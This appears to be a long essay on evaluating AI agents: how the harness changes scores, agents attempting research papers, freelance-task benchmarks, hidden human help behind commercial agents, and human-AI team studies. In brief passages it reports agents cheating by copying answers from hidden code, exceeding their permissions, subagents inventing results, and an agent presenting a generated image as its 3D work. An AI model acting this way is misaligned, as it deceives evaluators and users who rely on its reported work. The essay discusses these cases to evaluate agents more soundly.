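An answer that Sol copied from hidden code resembles one that Hans got from his questioner's head movements. In both cases the answer was correct, but the testers had accidentally left it within reach. To prevent this, WildClawBench adds the correct answers and grading scripts to the test environment only after the agent has finished. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review before deciding the scores. METR also believes that the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

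### Two harnesses for the same games

In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that designs AI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses on the same games from ARC-AGI-3. Players get no instructions and have to explore to find out the rules and the goal, so a model receives little of the usual brief and no help during the run. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take.

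As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes, the best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Those two scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
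| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the adapter added 35.9 points, and the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. At low effort, it added 80.5 points.

With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it saved. The adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation grew long, replaced older material with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

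OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

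Both changes look like general context management. They tell the model nothing about the games, such as a rule or the location of an exit, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and trains its models to work this way. OpenAI's staff did use information about the test, since they settled on these changes after studying Sol's failures on this benchmark, but the features they chose already existed for other purposes.

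ARC Prize didn't report the effect of each feature separately, so it is less clear which one helped Astra most. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to retain, so preserving the rest of the conversation may account for much of the gain.

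Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's earlier 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges that it made this mistake. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its product, compared with the model's existing score of 30.16%. Strands Agents produced the higher figure itself, and the two scores are comparable only if they cover the same games.

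### Everyday tasks in five harnesses

The Standard harness is deliberately minimal, so ARC Prize's results don't show how much a person's choice of finished product matters. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. It used five harnesses with their default tools, for 53,100 runs in total. People prepared these tasks thoroughly too. Developers filled each workspace with realistic files, a median of 188 per task, and four other people reviewed each task.

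On average, the harness made little difference. Mean pass rates ranged from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. The order of the leading models, however, changed from one harness to another:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
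| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% |

Astra leads Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since a model's score typically varied by about two points between attempts.

Koc and colleagues also calculated that, across the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.4%, with the rest due to particular pairings of model and harness and to chance. The model's share is so high partly because the test included some very weak models. Among the five best, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%.

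Claude Code had the lowest average but was the best harness for five of the 12 models, so calling it worse would be misleading. OpenAI's models did badly in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did better in OpenClaw and Hermes than in Claude Code, so models don't simply do best in their maker's product.

Some low scores have little to do with reasoning. Meta's Muse Wonder Full left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, so it failed those tasks regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Astra left no files in only 0.9% of its Claude Code runs, so its drop must have another cause.

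The choice of harness probably mattered less here than on ARC-AGI-3 because all five harnesses are finished products and the tasks are short. The median run took 1.3 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, so it required retaining less information than a game with hundreds of moves.

The scoring rule also affected the ranking of harnesses. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the files that supported their choice. The request asked for those files, so the rule is defensible, though the user would still have ended up at the right restaurant. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and spotting outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first.

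Six authors help maintain OpenClaw, but it came first by only 0.01 points, so the results do little to promote it. A greater concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks while also competing. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual grading decisions.

### Whether a harness counts as human help

Engineers write a harness to make up for things a model does badly, such as keeping track of a long game. On one view, this is human help and evaluators should subtract it. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness partly because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface. Using the same interface for every company also makes models easier to compare.

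An agent can't act without a harness, so the harness's effect can't simply be subtracted from its score. The 35.9 points that Astra gained at maximum effort are the difference between its scores in two harnesses, and they don't divide its score into a human part and a machine part. It is also debatable which harness is the natural baseline. The people who played the games remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, while Astra in the Standard harness had only its notes. On this view, the Standard harness removes an ability that OpenAI trained the model to use.

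OpenAI treats the harness as part of the system and recommends evaluations that use the same settings as its products. This makes economic sense because a harness is reused. If engineers spend 2,000 hours on one that then handles a million tasks, their work comes to about seven seconds per task, whereas an analyst who spends two minutes correcting each report must do so for every report. An employer who wants to know whether an agent needs a person's help during a task should therefore test it with its harness and count the harness's upkeep as a cost.

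This argument fails if engineers have to adapt the harness to every new kind of task. A harness with a hand-written maze solver might do very well on maze games, but its makers would have done part of the thinking. Evaluators can test for this by freezing the harness and running it on tasks its makers haven't seen. Astra's 99.9% nearly meets this standard because it came from ARC Prize's Semi-Private games, which are separate from the public games OpenAI used in July.

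### Harnesses that models write themselves

Models can also do some of this engineering. ARC Prize tried Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code in a sealed environment. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. It also wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

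Astra wrote these tools during the run, so they count as part of its autonomous performance, just as its notes do. But people supplied PRO-LONG and the environment for running code, which the human players didn't have. ARC Prize therefore treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It doesn't report how much the tools improved Astra's score.

A harness that a model writes once for use on many later tasks is closer to OpenAI's reusable component. It takes fewer human hours to produce, but may still take some. If engineers ask a model for 20 harnesses, test them all on a benchmark and keep the best, their selection contributes to the score, much as the analyst's does when she picks the right answer out of five. A stricter test would use new tasks to compare a human-written harness with one that the model wrote and chose without seeing the benchmark.

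## How agents perform on open-ended work without help

Work is *open-ended* when whoever does it must choose the intermediate goals and judge when it is finished. For example, a researcher has to decide which experiments would settle a question, and a designer has to decide when a drawing is good enough to send to the client. Engineers can easily pick the best of 20 harnesses when a benchmark scores each one, but a lot of professional work has no score.

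In 2026, agents could often do the technical steps of open-ended work alone. Most of their output still fell short of what the researcher or client wanted, but the share that was good enough rose quickly.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers or have learned them in training.

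One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect *distribution shift* in models that make predictions from tables of data. Distribution shift happens when new data stop resembling the data a model has relied on. For example, it would affect a model that forecasts a chain's sales if the chain closed half its shops.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting graphics processors (GPUs), its own computer and access to the open web. It could check its remaining time and money at any time, and delegate work to subagents, which are other agents it started. One subagent reviewed drafts as a conference referee would, and three outside AI tools also offered reviews. People framed the research by writing the questions, but they didn't hint at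 promising approaches or give feedback on the work.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fetched reviews by email and typeset complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When the researchers surveyed colleagues beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

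Apart from setting up accounts and files, people stepped in three times. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on distribution shift scored 1. The graders found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing still dense after the rewrite. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

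The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, and they found a few minor results interesting. For example, earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, but the personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

### From a hasty test to a rejected paper

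The agent working on distribution shift considered six approaches. Its first mistake was to test them too narrowly, using real tables of data but artificial shifts. It dropped all six within fourteen hours, with over 100 hours left before the original deadline.

After six ideas failed on artificial shifts, the agent decided that no such detector could exist and set out to write a paper arguing this. Those failures were weak evidence about a seventh idea, or about shifts that occur naturally. The analyst would make the same mistake if she searched six spreadsheets for the reason northern sales fell, didn't find it and told the board there wasn't one.

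The agent spent most of its remaining time defending this conclusion. It went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". The main flaw, according to its own final review, was that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agent generally responded to such criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and it did not go back to look for a better detector.

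The agent was still careful about details. When a replication seemed to contradict the paper, it checked the statistics and found an error. It declared the work finished 3.5 hours before the original deadline. After the extension, it submitted its final draft two hours early, with 59% of its model budget unspent.

Early on, the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no possible signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent did mostly competent work for days afterwards but didn't reverse that conclusion.

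The personas agent also stopped exploring too soon, but for the opposite reason. It planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some encouraging results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. When it later compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, the results overturned the paper's main claim. It spent nine hours of the extra day testing a new method, which failed.

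Both runs produced their most interesting ideas early, then thorough work on weaker ones. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personas paper, saw the agent's hypotheses grow "narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Agents may also learn little from repeated experience within a project. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8 and two other leading models kept notes on lessons from a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts.

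### Whether the research test was fair

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These are sources of bias, but I don't think they explain the result, because the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft either and raised many of the same objections.

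That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both papers were bad and the AI reviewers may reject everything. The experiment didn't test whether they would recognise a good paper.

A more serious gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The original papers took months and used far more computing power. Seven people wrote the personas paper and four wrote the other, so they could also correct one another. A good researcher working alone for six days might well have failed too.

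Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents faced only one question from each paper, had a computing budget based on the authors' estimates, and left much of their resources unused. The graders also objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. This is a good answer to the complaint that the agents had too little time, but it doesn't show how a person would have done. The agents also had to produce a paper, whereas a researcher with nothing to report can usually choose not to write one.

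The harness probably doesn't explain the poor results. When the researchers repeated the distribution-shift task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It did find a dataset with a naturally occurring shift, which was an improvement. But it managed its budget even worse, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

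In the AI Village, a project where agents pursue open-ended goals over long periods, agents tried to improve a model through further training. Poor choice of data was again a main cause of failure. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who reported that experiment, is a co-author of Kirgis's study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have successors. The pattern of settling early is more informative than the marks.

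### Freelance projects judged by people

The *Remote Labor Index*, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a larger test that uses 240 freelance projects clients had already paid professionals to complete. The projects include architectural plans, animations, music, data analysis and web apps. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

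In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent gets a client's brief and input files and must deliver finished work. Three people compare the result with a professional's version and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. At that rate, a client using Fable 5 would have to inspect about six deliveries on average to find one worth accepting.

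Some reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the 16.1% figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

Better models probably account for much of the rise from 2.5%, but the set-up also improved. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project, which the newer tests raised to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The newer tests also gave agents up to 24 hours and professional software, and added a second agent that criticised each delivery as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. The Center for AI Safety found that this helped, but doesn't report by how much.

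One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than the rings earlier AI models had made, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and no client would have accepted it as finished. In another project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

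Automated grading failed on this kind of work. The researchers built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human graders passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. To notice the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and AI judges are bad at operating 3D software for the same reason AI workers are. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress.

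The benchmark also excludes work that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

### Professional tasks judged by scripts

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, takes a different approach to judging. Programs score nearly all of the results by comparing them with a reference. More than 250 experts contributed projects from their own work, covering 55 fields from manufacturing to law.

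The team excludes tasks with no definite answer. It would reject "design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to rebuild a particular game, because a program can check that the map and characters match the original. In many tasks, the work must meet a condition before it gets any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest is.

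In the paper's main results, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully completed 24.0% of the tasks. It completed 38.1% of those in the easiest group and none in the hardest, where no agent completed more than one task in 38. Partial scores were much higher. GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% in the easiest group, so it often did much of a task but left something wrong or unfinished. The scores don't show whether an expert could fix the work in a few minutes or would have to start again.

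Three models took both this test and the Remote Labor Index, in the same makers' harnesses with some modifications:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 15.8% | 22.0% |

All three models scored higher when programs judged their work. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to the judges alone, but it is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. The models' ranking also changes, though GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart on the Remote Labor Index, a difference that could be chance.

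The figure of one task in four is already out of date. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for a revised set of 122 public tasks, of which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4%. Part of the increase comes from the revision, because Snorkel AI also reports 38.2% for Opus 5.5 on what appears to be the earlier version. By that comparison, newer models and set-ups raised the best score by about 14 points, and the new task set added roughly another five.

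### What agents have finished alone

The same standards should apply to successes. Kirgis and colleagues contrast the two rejected papers with their earlier experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a similar set-up to build an iPhone app and release it autonomously. That was a complete project with a real result, but an app, unlike a research paper, can be useful without containing anything new. One app also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

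Agents can also work out an unstated goal, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games, even with the Standard harness. But those games have definite rules and win conditions, so a player who has chosen the wrong goal eventually finds out. The agent that decided no detector could exist had no such signal. It had only criticism from reviewers, which it could answer by adding another caveat.

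Astra's proofs of Erdős conjectures fit this pattern, since a proof checker confirmed each one. But agents have also succeeded at work that people rather than software had to judge. According to Scale Labs, the early successes on the Remote Labor Index included sound effects, logos, advertisements and written reports.

How long a job takes a person doesn't reliably predict whether an agent can do it, either. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the freelance projects and found that agents' success rate didn't fall as the projects took people longer. In minutes, agents did some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

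### People working behind the agent

Researchers who run a test can record when a person helps the agent, but customers of a commercial agent often can't tell when this happens. In September 2026, Meta was testing a "human concierge" for Muse, its personal agent, which phones businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. When Muse couldn't complete a call, it could pass the request to a human contractor, who made the call.

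Shivam relays the details in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, from internal posts that Reuters saw. Meta had turned the feature on for half of its employees. One reported that an insurance company kept hanging up when it realised an AI was calling. A vice-president wrote that human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time and that AI-only calls did worse.

The account includes no figure for the AI-only calls, so we can't calculate how much the contractors added. If they mostly took over calls that had already failed, the two groups of calls also differed in difficulty. A Meta spokesperson said the company would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

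Google did something similar with Duplex, an earlier system that phoned restaurants. In 2019, about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and people had to intervene in 15% of the rest. Put together, these figures mean that a person took part in about 36% of the calls:

25% + (75% × 15%) = 36%

A customer whose table was booked could not tell whether Duplex had made the call autonomously. If every call had succeeded, customers would have seen a 100% success rate, but Duplex would have completed about 64% of the calls on its own.

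Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also had people check its shopping agent's purchases. Shivam describes a test in which the agent took eight hours to buy toothpaste, after an earlier attempt failed because the product was out of stock. The company called the human role "occasional support" and didn't disclose how often people stepped in.

Several start-ups now sell this mixture openly. Vesti.bg, relaying a CNBC report, describes three: Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo. Wajo's workers make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Duckbill lets other companies' software pass tasks to its network of people.

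One Dazzle customer needed a window repaired and a glass top for a table, among other jobs. The agent confused the two and began working out whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker noticed and took over.

None of this is necessarily deceptive, and a customer may not care whether a person or an AI makes the phone call. But the difference matters to anyone using a product's success as evidence of what AI can do alone. It also matters for privacy, because customers may tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a stranger in a call centre.

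Benchmarks sometimes include this kind of help too. Kirgis and colleagues point to a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train small models. According to the note, a person prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. The person gave no advice about the task but decided for the agent that the work wasn't finished.

### Four causes of failure

The crude prongs on Fable 5's ring and the phone calls that the insurance company cut off both count as failures, but they say different things about the agent. The useful question is what would have fixed each one:

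| Cause | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Fable 5 modelled the ring's prongs badly | A more capable model, or a person who does that part |
| Lack of access | The insurance company hung up on Muse | Permission, an account or a human voice |
| Poor choice of goal | The research agent set out to show that no detector could exist | Somebody who redirects the work |
| Failure to notice errors | Dazzle's agent tried to fit a table top into a window | Somebody who points out the mistake |

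Lack of access is the easiest cause to rule out for the Center for AI Safety's agents. They had over 30 professional applications, so missing software explains few of their failures. Access may matter a lot in commercial use. If a company refuses to talk to machines, a more intelligent model wouldn't help Muse, but a change in the company's policy could quickly raise Muse's success rate.

Skill and choice of goal are harder to separate. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. They blame a lack of specialist knowledge. For instance, agents often improvised scripts for jobs that an expert would do in dedicated software. An agent that doesn't know how professionals do a job is also likely to choose poor intermediate goals, so one failure can belong in both rows.

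Failure to notice errors explains only part of the research result, because the agents also misjudged how much the errors mattered. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The AI reviews included the flaws that the human graders cared about most, but they also included many minor complaints, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. On the freelance projects, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely criticised it, so it added the second agent.

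GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is hard to place in the table. Lack of skill explains the malformed 3D model, but not why the agent presented a picture that didn't come from that model.

Unsupervised agents have also exceeded their permissions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes tests for this behaviour. But exceeding permissions is a failure of authorisation and may take considerable skill.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become locked into an early belief. Another experiment could settle this, though rereading the logs probably won't. At hour fourteen, Nguyen could tell the agent only that its tests were too narrow to rule anything out. If the agent then found a working detector, that would show it had the skill but had chosen the wrong goal. If it failed again, it would need help with the research itself.

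## Human-AI teams compared with people and AI alone

If Nguyen had redirected the research agent at hour fourteen, they might have written a better paper than the agent did alone. That would show that his input helped the agent, but not whether he would have done better without the agent. Most experiments on human-AI teams compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. They don't test the AI by itself, so they can't show whether the team does better than the AI alone.

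Experiments that compare a human-AI team only with the person working alone can measure *augmentation*, the team's score minus the person's solo score. Measuring *synergy*, the team's score minus the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores, also requires testing the AI alone.

Suppose an analyst answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, an AI system answers 90%, and together they answer 75%. Augmentation, the team's score minus the analyst's, is +15 points. Synergy, the team's score minus the better of the two individual scores, is −15 points. The same result can therefore be reported as a gain or a loss.

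It takes no strange behaviour to produce a score of 75%. If the analyst and the AI make their mistakes independently, 100 questions divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 54 | 6 |
| Analyst wrong | 36 | 4 |

On 42 questions, either she or the AI is right, but not both. If she chooses between their answers by coin toss, she gets 21 of the 42 on average, for a total of 75. With perfect judgement she would get all 42 and score 96. Always siding with the AI would get her 36 of them and match its score of 90, so she needs more than 36 to beat it.

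If a team chose between the person's answer and the AI's by tossing a coin, it would on average score midway between the two. A team that scores above that midpoint has some ability to tell whose answer is right.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

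Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
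| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work splits naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision,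 and the person then picked the final answer.

The largest difference depended on who was better at the task. One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Average of the two | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 77% | 90% |

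Both teams beat the average of their two members, but only the one identifying birds beat its better member. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation could account for part of the difference, since people who tend to stick with their own answers lose less accuracy when they are usually right. But the participants would have scored 81% on the birds if they had always kept their own answers, so they must also have recognised many of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong.

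In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the results may not apply to agents that do most of the work while a person directs them. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. The analyst's sales report could be such a task if she can't write the database queries and the agent doesn't know about the relocated shops.

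### Newer experiments with generative AI

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Average augmentation was +0.53 and average synergy was −0.35.

The synergy figure comes from only 171 results, fewer than a tenth of the total, because the other studies didn't test the AI alone. Those studies could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that teams have become worse, because the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies, their intervals overlap, and removing eight outlying experiments from the newer one changes its synergy figure to −0.20.

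Better AI can raise augmentation while lowering synergy. In the newer analysis, augmentation was greater where the AI was stronger than the person, and these cases were concentrated in decision tasks. People and AI working alone performed about equally well on creation tasks.

Teams also did better by both measures when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. The evidence is still exploratory because the researchers tested one feature at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons. Tasks that are easy to split may also suit teams for other reasons.

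AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company audited the decisions. That model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after reading them, and disagreed only where it couldn't get the full text. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

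Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the papers had conditions that told participants the right answers.

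Synergy tended to be higher when participants learned the right answer after each case, especially if the AI also explained its advice. It averaged −0.31 when participants got explanations but no answers and +0.30 when they got both, though the second figure rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. No experiment randomly assigned whether participants learned the answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Learning the answers could still plausibly help, because an explanation can make wrong advice sound right, and people who never see the outcome can't find out which explanations to distrust. People in many real jobs have this problem, including the analyst if nobody audits her reports.

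### Members of the public with medical questions

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether AI helps people who are ill decide if they should see a doctor and how urgently. The Oxford-led team worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), people who asked an AI made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

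heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* points out that models do very well in medical exams. Exam scores aren't a proper baseline for synergy, because exam questions differ from the trial's scenarios. Tests with simulated patients are closer to real use, but EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that they didn't predict how poorly people would do with the models either.

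Good advice has to get through three steps. The user must describe the relevant symptoms, the model must suggest the right course of action, and the user must recognise that suggestion and act on it. If these steps succeed 80%, 90% and 70% of the time (invented figures), the user makes the right decision through the model's advice in about half of cases:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 50%

An exam tests only the middle step, because the model receives a complete case and its answer is marked directly. The same model would therefore score 90% on an exam.

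To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). Thirty conversations are too few to say how much each problem contributed.

The missing symptoms resemble the details missing from agents' task statements, except that a patient may not know which details matter. A doctor would ask about them. The trial probably exaggerates this problem a little, because people with real pain may describe it more fully than people working from a scenario. The researchers conclude that current models aren't ready for direct patient care.

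### Physicians who see the AI's answer

Physicians should have less trouble with the first step, since they know which symptoms matter. But trials show that they also fail to use good advice at the last step.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Augmentation, the team's gain over physicians alone, was therefore about +2 points, and synergy, its gain over the model alone, was about −14, though the test of the model alone was exploratory. In a second trial, 92 physicians made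 decisions about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an AI system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers, and tested it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

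The published counts also show how often CORA itself was right:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians' final score was 11.8 points higher than their unaided score (augmentation of +11.8) but 4.9 points lower than CORA's (synergy of −4.9). It was slightly above 79.2%, the average of CORA's score and the physicians' unaided score.

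The physicians finished with 608 right answers, 36 fewer than if they had always accepted CORA's. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, and in another 6 they abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. But they kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only they were right. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have been right in 94% of cases. The physicians had knowledge that CORA lacked, but they lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

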